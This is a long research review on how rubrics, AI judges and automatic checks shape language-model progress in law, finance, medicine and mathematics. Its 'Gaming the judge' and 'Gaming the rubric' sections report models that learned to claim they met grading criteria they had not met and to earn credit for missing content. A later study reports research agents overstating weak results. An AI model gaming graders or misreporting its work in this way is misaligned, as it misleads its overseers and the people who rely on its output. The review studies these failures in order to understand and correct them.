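E is the score on hard questions after training on easy ones, H is the score on hard questions after training on hard ones, and U is the score on hard questions without training. If the untrained model gets 50% right, and training raises this to 60% with hard questions and 58% with easy ones, then training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gain from training on hard ones.

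Hase and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on school and college science questions, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. They counted both fine-tuning and putting solved examples in the request as training. Training on easy questions usually recovered 70–100% of the gain from training on hard ones. Easy questions could work better than hard ones if the hard answers contained more errors or cost more to collect. The researchers suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has.

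A later study found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions were for AI systems by using the results of thousands of models. Their formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a model and a question in place of two answers:

P(correct) = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the question)

In one study, researchers divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training. On a harder version of MMLU, for example, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half.

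The disagreement between the two studies is partly about what "hard" means. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that such measures poorly predict which questions are hard for models. Questions that people find hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make transfer look stronger than it is.

However, human difficulty is the more relevant measure for the prediction about lay raters because it determines which answers people can judge, so the earlier result may still apply. But both studies trained models on correct answers rather than on preferences. Kordi and colleagues cite a study closer to RLHF, in which Sun and colleagues found that reward models transferred from easy to hard problems better than fine-tuned language models did.

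The corresponding training example would also need to be a valuation rather than a letter, and simple enough for a lay rater to check, such as a valuation of a company with one product and one loan. These studies give some reason to hope that such examples would help with slightly harder valuations, but much less reason to expect that they would help with valuing a bank.

### The missing legal and valuation tasks

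None of these comparisons includes expert-graded legal memos or company valuations. MMLU has questions about law and accounting, but a model can choose the right option without being able to write sound advice. No stage-by-stage results published in 2026 appear to cover such expert-graded work either. The evidence on prose is nearly as limited, because AlpacaEval measures an AI judge's preferences.

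Researchers could fill part of the gap with the published SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 3. They could have each version write the same letters, legal memos and valuations, then have editors, lawyers and analysts grade them blind. This would show how OLMo 3's preference stage affects professional work. Testing the prediction would require another preference-training run from the same SFT model, using lay raters' choices between that model's own answers.

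## Bringing expert judgement into training

If legal memos and valuations lag because lay raters can't judge them, training on expert judgement should help them catch up. The ideal experiment would train one copy of a model on lay raters' choices and another on experts' judgements of the same answers, then have other experts grade both models' work blind. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. But several groups have trained models on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and some have compared the results with training on rewards that are cheaper to produce.

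### From an expert's criteria to a reward

Doctors and lawyers can't read every answer that a model writes during training. A rubric lets them set out once what a good answer to a particular request needs, and an AI judge does the marking. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. An expert lists criteria for one request and gives each a weight.
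2. The model being trained writes several answers to the request.
3. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. The answer's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria.
5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For the last step, Gunjal and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

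advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

One of their examples concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 units in the first four hours. A lay rater might well prefer an answer that works through the formula clearly and recommends 780. With the rubric, the judge only has to check whether the answer recommends about 150.

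Marking several criteria also gives the model more to learn from than a pass or fail, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. With pass-or-fail marking, if each answer passes with probability p, all eight answers in a group get the same mark with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. When p is 10%, this happens in 43% of groups, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

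### A rubric for a valuation memo

The company in the earlier example is worth $167 million, assuming 2% growth and a discount rate of 8%. If it owes $60 million, its shares are worth $107 million. An analyst writes three criteria for a memo on the value of the shares, and an AI judge marks three memos.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifies the discount rate | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
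| Reconciles the cash flows with the accounts | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests the terminal value (the value of the years after the detailed forecast) | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Memo A doesn't subtract the debt and values the shares at $167 million, which is 56% too high. Memo B subtracts it. The advantages are +1.14 for A, +0.16 for B and −1.30 for C, so training favours the memo with the worst mistake. The analyst took the deduction for granted and didn't list it as a criterion. Adding a fourth criterion for subtracting the debt, with a weight of 5, would lower A's reward to 0.67 and raise B's to 0.87.

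Other errors can get past the criteria that are there:

- A memo may justify the 8% rate by citing an industry average, although this company is riskier than most. At 10%, the company would be worth only $125 million.
- It may state that the cash flows match the accounts when they don't. A judge without the accounts can't tell.
- It may test growth rates only from 1.9% to 2.1%, which gives a reassuring range of $164–169 million. Rates from 1% to 3% give $143–200 million.

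More precise criteria would catch these errors too, but the analyst would have to foresee each of them.

### Gains in medicine

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical requests, using several rewards. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
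| AI judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

In the rubric runs shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. In the main experiments, this worked better than adding up weighted marks.

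Using either a reference answer or a rubric improved on plain scoring by about eight points, and using both improved on it by twelve. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, so a good answer may convey an expert's knowledge about as well as a list of criteria does. *ClinAlign* (2026) found more benefit from physicians' time, because rubrics they had edited trained a better model than the unedited drafts. However, rubrics based on a set of general health principles did about as well.

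Rubrics written by models can also repeat mistakes in the question. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics gives credit for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini did the grading both in training and for the main results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. Scores also rose on a multiple-choice science test, which depends much less on a judge, but the relative gain over plain scoring was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

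Clinicians did the grading in *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trained a model in simulated clinical encounters. In a blinded comparison on 97 cases, 90.7% of their ratings favoured the trained model over Gemini 3.5 Flash for gathering complete information, and 75.3% favoured its management plans. For empathy and tone, 29.9% favoured the trained model, 8.2% favoured Gemini and the rest were ties. The largest gains were in skills that take clinical training to judge. However, tone may have had less room to improve, and the simulated encounters may have mattered as much as the way they were scored.

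### Lawyers' verdicts on a legal model

The most detailed expert-judged results in law come from Thomson Reuters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal and other professional work. Subject experts wrote requests and helped refine the rubrics. For reasoning and drafting, an AI judge scored responses from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, and the reward used the geometric mean of the scores. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3, so fluent writing can't fully make up for a serious weakness.

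Thirty-five attorney editors then ran blind comparisons of Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. On legal requests, they preferred Thomson in 54–64% of comparisons and the other system in 26–33%. They also rated each answer from 0 to 100 on several qualities. Thomson led by 5–10 points on completeness and 6–9 on usefulness, but on legal soundness it ranged from 1.2 points behind to 2.4 ahead.

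These results can't show what the training achieved, because Thomson could search legal databases while its competitors could search only the web. When Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a version that could search only news, lawyers preferred the full system 57% of the time and the news-only version 24%.

### Fact-checking as a reward

The developers also rewarded accuracy directly. For long research reports, an AI judge split the text into claims and checked each against the sources cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim scored 1, a partly supported one 0.5, one without a supporting source 0.1, one with an irrelevant source 0.05, and a contradicted one 0. The judge reconsidered unsupported claims if they followed from supported ones. The reward was the average of these scores.

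Suppose a report makes ten claims, of which six are supported, two are partly supported, one has no source and one is contradicted. Its reward is 0.71. Deleting the unsourced and contradicted claims would raise the reward to 0.88 without adding anything useful, so this reward alone would favour cautious, short reports. A separate reward for completeness counteracts this.

Another reward checked whether cited authorities existed in a database, the remedy suggested earlier for invented references. A third discouraged models from repeatedly citing one easily found source.

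The table compares the finished model's research reports with those of the model it started from. GPT-4.1 graded the reports, using experts' rubrics for the legal and tax ones.

| Reports | Completeness, before → after | Factuality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Legal (53) | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Tax (48) | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Journalism (100) | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.82 |

Completeness rose in all three fields, while factuality fell slightly, perhaps by chance. The fact-checking reward may still have helped. An intermediate version, which the developers had adjusted to change its values, scored only 0.71 for factuality on the legal reports, so later training may have restored factuality lost earlier. The later stages also included further pretraining and DPO, so the results can't be credited to any one reward.

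### What exists for finance

Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a four-part rubric, then trained a small model to rewrite queries so that a search engine would find the answer. They present the method as a way to train financial assistants, but they tested it on general-knowledge questions.

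Searching with the original question put an answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time. Training with a pass-or-fail reward lowered this to 68.0%. An automatic reward with partial credit produced usable differences in marks in 41% of groups, up from 6.5%, but the success rate only returned to 71.9%. Adding the experts' rubric raised it to 74.0%. So a small amount of expert judgement helped even after partial credit had made identical marks less common.

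There seems to be no experiment in which analysts' judgements trained a model and other analysts then graded its valuations.

### AI judges as substitutes for experts

All these methods rely on an AI judge to apply the experts' criteria. The best judges do this about as consistently as people. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. On a measure that weights recognising met and unmet criteria equally, the models scored 79–81 out of 100, within the range of agreement between human graders.

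In law, general ability seems to matter more than specialised training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *LegalRewardBench* that strong general-purpose models were the most reliable judges of legal answers, ahead of existing fine-tuned reward models. The benchmark may favour models that judge like the automatic judges that helped to build it, although people checked the results.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, turned legal experts' criteria into rewards for Chinese law. The criteria covered writing style, the facts and statutes an answer should mention, and the chain of reasoning. DPO on pairs chosen by these criteria improved all three. But legal experts' criteria are not always a better guide than a good general-purpose reward model. When the researchers used rewards to select answers on a set of legal tasks, the rubric for facts and statutes raised the average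 score from 49.6 to 60.3, while a general-purpose reward model raised it to 68.0.

Chen and colleagues had less success with reward models. On open-ended professional tasks, the reward models' scores correlated so weakly with quality that picking the highest-scoring answer was little better than picking at random. The results may differ because Cai and colleagues' candidate answers came from several models, while Chen and colleagues' came from one and were probably more alike. Preference training usually compares answers from a single model, so Chen and colleagues' result may be the better guide to it.

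Even a capable judge may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Chen and colleagues measured this by having judges score each answer repeatedly, then calculated

signal-to-noise ratio = spread of marks between answers / spread of marks for the same answer

Rewards with a higher ratio were more likely to improve during training. But the ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge who always prefers neat tables would also get a high ratio.

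### Gaming the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested what happens when a model trains against a weak judge. They used medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had the three leading models recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share all three rejected rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench scores peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of their gain, though the training reward kept rising.

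Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or only mentioned the right topic. In the valuation example, a judge might count the sentence "we considered the terminal value" as a test of that value.

Wang, Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in *OPD Before RL* (2026). They first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and had been told to maximise its score. They then applied reinforcement learning with science rubrics. The model increasingly wrote that it had met criteria it had not met. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete and that the answer met the rubric, and the judge gave it full marks.

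After 600 steps, 75% of its answers contained this kind of wording. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a second model, which had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions instead of its finished answers, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

The first method doesn't always fail this badly. With a different judge, which had to quote evidence for each criterion, models trained by that method scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the same benchmark. But in another run, without the instruction to maximise the score, the model learned to write outlines that earned credit for missing content. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies the same fault in training for medical tasks and calls it "vacuous credit".

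### Gaming the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer, as with the forgotten debt. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when given the medical rubrics, but the original model's on 78.4% when judging without them.

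The judges without rubrics also rated each quality from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The cause may be what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% to being correct or leaving something out. The trained answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. It is easier to list what an answer should include than everything that could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had likewise found that removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference to their results, and suggested that models have difficulty writing useful ones.

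Experts may write more balanced rubrics. In HealthBench, where the criteria came from physicians, about 22% of the weight concerns correctness or things to avoid. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with and without rubrics disagreed on HealthBench in the same way, so the HealthBench gains reported earlier don't show that the answers improved overall.

### Errors that the training record can't reveal

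In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the problem mathematically for pass-or-fail checks. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is

p × (1 − q)

Training raises the share of answers that evaluators approve, but the share of approved answers that are wrong can rise too. If the first goes from 50% to 80% while the second goes from 10% to 50%, the reward improves, but the share of all answers that are both approved and correct falls from 45% to 40%.

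They also prove that nobody can reliably detect this from the training record alone. A check might accept exactly the same valuations in two cases, even though all of them are sound in one case and some omit the company's debts in the other. The model would learn the same things in both cases and the training records would be identical, so collecting more verdicts from the same check wouldn't help.

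Some warning signs may still work in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model its rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as training succeeds. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the leading models' marks peaked. But this signal depends on the rubric being a good guide. A model that had fully learned the three-part valuation rubric could show a small gap and still leave the debt out of its valuation.

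Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. They derive a correction to training that uses these audits to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty reward. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline.

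### Whether an AI judge only moves the problem

One objection to all these methods is that an AI judge rewards whatever looks good to it, so replacing lay raters with AI only changes which judge can be misled. The models that learned to claim compliance are good evidence for this, as is the finding that weak and strong judges make the same kinds of mistake.

But the number of mistakes the judge makes also matters. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger judge did. With the stronger judge, overall quality fell less than half as much in medicine (0.95 points instead of 2.26) and about a fifth as much in science (0.31 instead of 1.65). A rubric also makes some faults easier to find and fix. For example, one extra instruction to the judge exposed the empty claims of compliance.

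Some of the evidence for the objection also rests on AI judges. The AI judges that preferred the original medical answers gave long ones lower ratings, whereas the lawyers who tested Thomson rated its more complete answers as more useful. Doctors might have rated the longer medical answers higher than the AI judges did, although they would presumably object to the false claims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger model to check a weaker judge, warns that the stronger model "is not ground truth".

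The objection is strongest where the rubric leaves something out, because a better judge can't enforce a criterion that nobody wrote. Experts may help more by checking some of the highest-scoring answers during training than by writing longer rubrics beforehand. An analyst who read a few of the highest-scoring valuation memos would soon notice that none of them subtracted the debt.

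## How fast scores have risen in writing, law, finance, mathematics and code

The prediction's third premise is that preference training contributes enough to overall progress for its uneven effects to show in finished models. If all three premises were true, scores should have risen faster in writing than in law, finance or mathematics. Instead, mathematics scores have risen fastest by a wide margin, and writing scores have been among the slowest to rise in the subjects with usable figures. These comparisons need some care, because scores can be much easier to raise on one test than on another.

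### Why a point on one test isn't a point on another

The highest realistic score varies by test. Lambert notes that scores on most benchmarks level off at 90–95%, and that wrong official answers are a common problem. Other official answers are debatable. One question in LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, is where the US rules of civil procedure describe notice requirements. The official answer is Rule 4, but Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a ranking by a company that tests models on professional work, explains that Rule 5 also deals with notice.

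The rule for combining marks can matter even more. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks AI agents on 120 legal tasks that require reading and editing files. In November 2026 the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks, because passing a task requires meeting every criterion. If each task had 35 criteria and the model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would pass about 27% of tasks. Raising that chance to 98% would add less than two points to the criteria score but lift the pass rate from about 27% to 49%.

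Scores also vary with testing conditions. Lambert reports that giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long raised its score by 6–15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can complete tasks at the command line. For SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Digital Applied (2026) reports a 17.3-point gap between a developer's own figure and the score under standard conditions.

### Converting scores to a common measure

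Percentages also hide how much a model has improved near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of its errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes about nine tenths. Odds, used earlier for OLMo 3, allow for this. If the success rate goes from p₁ to p₂,

change in log-odds = log(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − log(p₁/(1 − p₁))

GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, scores 80.5% on LegalBench, or odds of 4.1 to 1. Claude Fable 5, from around June 2026, scores 88.6%, or 7.7 to 1. Over those roughly 2.6 years, the odds rose by a factor of 1.9 and the log-odds by 0.63. The log-odds therefore rose by an average of 0.24 a year, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.3 each year.

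The result depends heavily on the highest score a model can achieve. If faulty questions limit even a perfect model to 95%, both scores should be divided by 0.95 before they are compared, and the total factor becomes 2.5. If the limit is 90%, the factor becomes 7.3. Legal reasoning may therefore have improved much more than one would infer from the raw scores.

Odds don't remove every difference between tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability by fitting an S-shaped curve to each, a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. A simple version of the curve is

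p = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where s is its steepness. The change in log-odds is then s times the gain in capability. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and a small gain can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. LegalBench mixes many kinds of task, so its curve is probably shallower. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that no benchmark, rating or index has units that correspond to equal amounts of ability.

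Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's time horizon, h, as the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which evaluates AI systems, fits a formula equivalent to

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

where t is the length of the task. On METR's own software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds on a given task by about 1.8.

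By this measure, horizons in contest mathematics, scientific questions and software were doubling every two to six months in early 2025, while those in self-driving were doubling about every 20 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40–100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. A program can check many of these computer tasks too, so ease of checking can't fully explain the differences between domains.

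METR did not estimate time horizons for writing, law or finance, and its estimates for individual models are uncertain. METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Odds are therefore more practical than horizons for comparing all five subjects.

### The record in each subject

For writing, the best public series comes from blind votes on Arena. Arena (2026) gave the leading model for creative writing a rating of 1,487 on 3 March, with an uncertainty of 18 points either way. By 22 November, the leader on Arena was Claude Fable 5.2, with 1,525. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 38 points means winning about 55% of comparisons:

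P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, people from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an industry expert's. The score is the share of tasks on which the model's work wins or ties. GPT-4o scored 13.7% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs*), GPT-5 scored 38.8% (CoinGeek), and GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% (Fortune, 2025).

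Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives figures for finance and code. TaxEval grades both the answer and the reasoning on more than 1,500 expert-verified tax questions. Finance Agent tests the work of a junior financial analyst, including research and projections.

The mathematics scores are from FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of original problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 97.6% in September 2026, on a revised version of the problems.

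Most dates in the table are when developers released the models.

| Test | Grader | Earlier score | Later score | Change in odds | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: Arena creative writing | Visitors' blind votes | Mar 2026: 1,487 | Nov 2026: 1,525 | × 1.2 | × 1.4 | Arena |
| Law: LegalBench | Mostly answer keys | Nov 2023: 80.5% | Jun 2026: 88.6% | × 1.9 | × 1.3 | Vals AI |
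| Law: HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Two AI judges with written criteria | Sep 2026: 7.1% | Nov 2026: 16.3% | × 2.5 | Period too short | Vals AI |
| Finance: TaxEval v2 | Marks for answer and reasoning | Nov 2024: 74.5% | Feb 2026: 77.1% | × 1.2 | × 1.1 | Stanford HAI |
| Finance: Finance Agent v1.1 | Marks on questions written with experts | Aug 2025: 52.2% | Feb 2026: 63.3% | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | Stanford HAI |
| Mixed professional work: GDPval | Professionals | May 2024: 13.7% | Dec 2025: 70.9% | × 15 | × 5.6 | BusinessGhana, Fortune |
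| Code: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Automatic tests | Feb 2025: 20% | Early 2026: 77.3% | × 14 | × 14 | Stanford HAI |
| Mathematics: FrontierMath Tier 4 | Automatic check of answers | Jul 2025: 5% | Sep 2026: 97.6% | × 770 | × 300 | QbitAI, OpenAI |

The final odds in the last row are imprecise. The published percentages fit a set of 41 problems, which would mean GPT-6 Astra solved 40, and one more failure would have roughly halved its odds. But the rise doesn't depend on that one problem or on the revision. On the original problems, the best score reached 31.3% by the end of 2025, a nearly ninefold increase in the odds in about five months.

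The legal agent series is also uncertain. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on only 120 tasks, so chance could account for several points of the difference. Chance could also explain much of the rise on TaxEval.

### Which prediction fits better

FrontierMath is near the top of the table and writing is near the bottom, the opposite of what we would expect if scores rose fastest where lay raters can judge answers most easily. Few people without mathematical training could understand a Tier 4 problem, let alone compare two solutions.

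Voters who choose carelessly pull win rates towards 50%, so the writing series could understate progress, as a defender of the lay-rater prediction might argue. If half the votes were random, the careful voters would prefer November's leader to March's about 61% of the time. The odds would then grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, which is still far below the growth in code and mathematics.

The defender could also say that the series starts too late. Models learned to write fluently before 2024, and the first preference-trained chat models may have produced the largest gain. The Arena figures cover less than nine months of 2026, and no comparable series exists for ordinary letters. The experiments on literary passages described earlier can't substitute for one, because they used different texts and readers. The prediction may therefore have been true of early chat models, but it doesn't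 describe recent progress.

Verifier's law fits better, since the two fastest-rising series both have automatic checks. LegalBench is harder to reconcile with it, because the odds grew by only 1.3 a year even though most of the tasks have answer keys. Even if the maximum score were 90%, the rate would be only about 2.1.

Both predictions imply slow progress on work that only experts can judge, but on GDPval the odds that a model would match or beat a professional rose by a factor of 5.6 a year. That was a faster rise than in any of the measures of writing, law or finance that cover more than two months. However, GDPval covers many occupations, so a high average could hide poor valuations. Professionals may also reward presentation. CoinGeek reports that GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher overall score of 47%.

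No later GDPval scores are comparable with these. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks newer models, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866, but it uses a different grading method and rates models relative to each other.

Written proofs also fall between machine-checkable and expert-judged work. On IMO-ProofBench, whose olympiad-style problems require a full argument in ordinary language, GPT-5.1 scored 7.1% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 35.7%, according to Stanford HAI. The Aletheia system scored 91.9%. A formal proof checker can't mark such proofs directly, but an automated grader's scores correlated with human experts' at 0.93 or more. Models may therefore improve quickly at a task even when the method for checking their work is imperfect.

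### One pair of models on seven tests

The series above are hard to compare because they cover different periods and developers. Looking at two successive models from one company on many tests avoids that problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published scores for both.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | × 8.3 |
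| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% | × 2.3 |
| Internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | × 1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 96.0% | × 1.4 |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5% | 63.4% | × 1.1 |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | × 1.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | × 1.1 |

Scores again rose most in mathematics and rose little in medicine, which takes expertise to judge. They also rose little in design, although people can judge at least some of it by looking. OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded those tasks, so the results are weak evidence about lay raters.

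The gap between the two software tests is larger than the gap between software engineering and medicine. Scores on the two tests may even move in opposite directions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both tests on the same two models, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the other model on Terminal-Bench but lower on DeepSWE (68% against 72%). A single test can therefore be misleading about a whole subject, and law and finance have only a few tests each.

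### AI research that experts judge

In AI research, a program can measure whether a new training method makes a model faster or more accurate, but only experts can judge whether a study answers an interesting question convincingly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the second kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

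The agents did all the engineering without help. Most of their failures were errors of judgement. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Each dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Poor evaluation alone doesn't explain this. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the studies. Good criticism may be of little use if the model doesn't know how to act on it or hasn't been trained to.

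By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases in which agents beat human experts on research tasks with an automatic score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Verifier's law explains this contrast, but the lay-rater prediction doesn't, because lay raters can't judge either kind of research. But the open-ended projects were also longer and less clearly defined, which could explain the failures even if their results had been just as easy to check.

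The study has other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The study covered only two research questions, although Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured ability at only one time, so it can't show how fast that ability is improving.

### A general factor

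Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

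Some of this correlation is almost inevitable in any sample that spans several years, because a large model from 2025 beats a small one from 2019 on nearly everything. Researchers also disagree about how many factors explain the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single general factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

A general factor makes it harder to credit progress in one subject to training in that subject. But subjects that share a general factor can still improve at different rates. Suppose three successive models score 80%, 82% and 84% in law and 5%, 50% and 98% in mathematics. The rank correlation between the two subjects is 1, although the odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of 1.3 in law and more than 900 in mathematics.

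The correlations also provide little evidence about work that people have to judge. The main benchmarks in Epoch AI's first component cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and nearly all are scored automatically. None of them requires a model to produce a story, a legal memo or a company valuation.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A smaller second factor, on which Claude models scored high, slightly supports the contingent explanation. High scores on this factor reflected strength in agentic tasks and weakness in vision and advanced mathematics,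 which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time.

### Automatic rewards, investment and data

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the most obvious alternative explanation for the fast progress in mathematics and code. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of software tasks that models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The essay links the acceleration to rising spending on reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that makes up a large share of total spending.

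Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that gains from this kind of training should be narrow. Late in pretraining, a model can learn about three bits of information from each token. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt, where p is the chance of success. That is one bit when p is 50% and only 0.29 when p is 5%. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at least 30,000 times less information per token than in pretraining. Ord's hypothesis is that reinforcement learning can still produce great depth in the subjects developers choose, but with less of the broad improvement that pretraining brought. The amount of information isn't the same as its usefulness, as Ord acknowledges.

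If this is right, we can infer little about valuations from FrontierMath scores. The scores reflect which subjects developers chose to work on as well as how easy those subjects are to check. Lambert says that AI companies work to raise their scores on 50 or more benchmarks, and popular benchmarks reflect the training goals of their time. The developers' choice of subject alone would make progress in mathematics and code look unusually fast.

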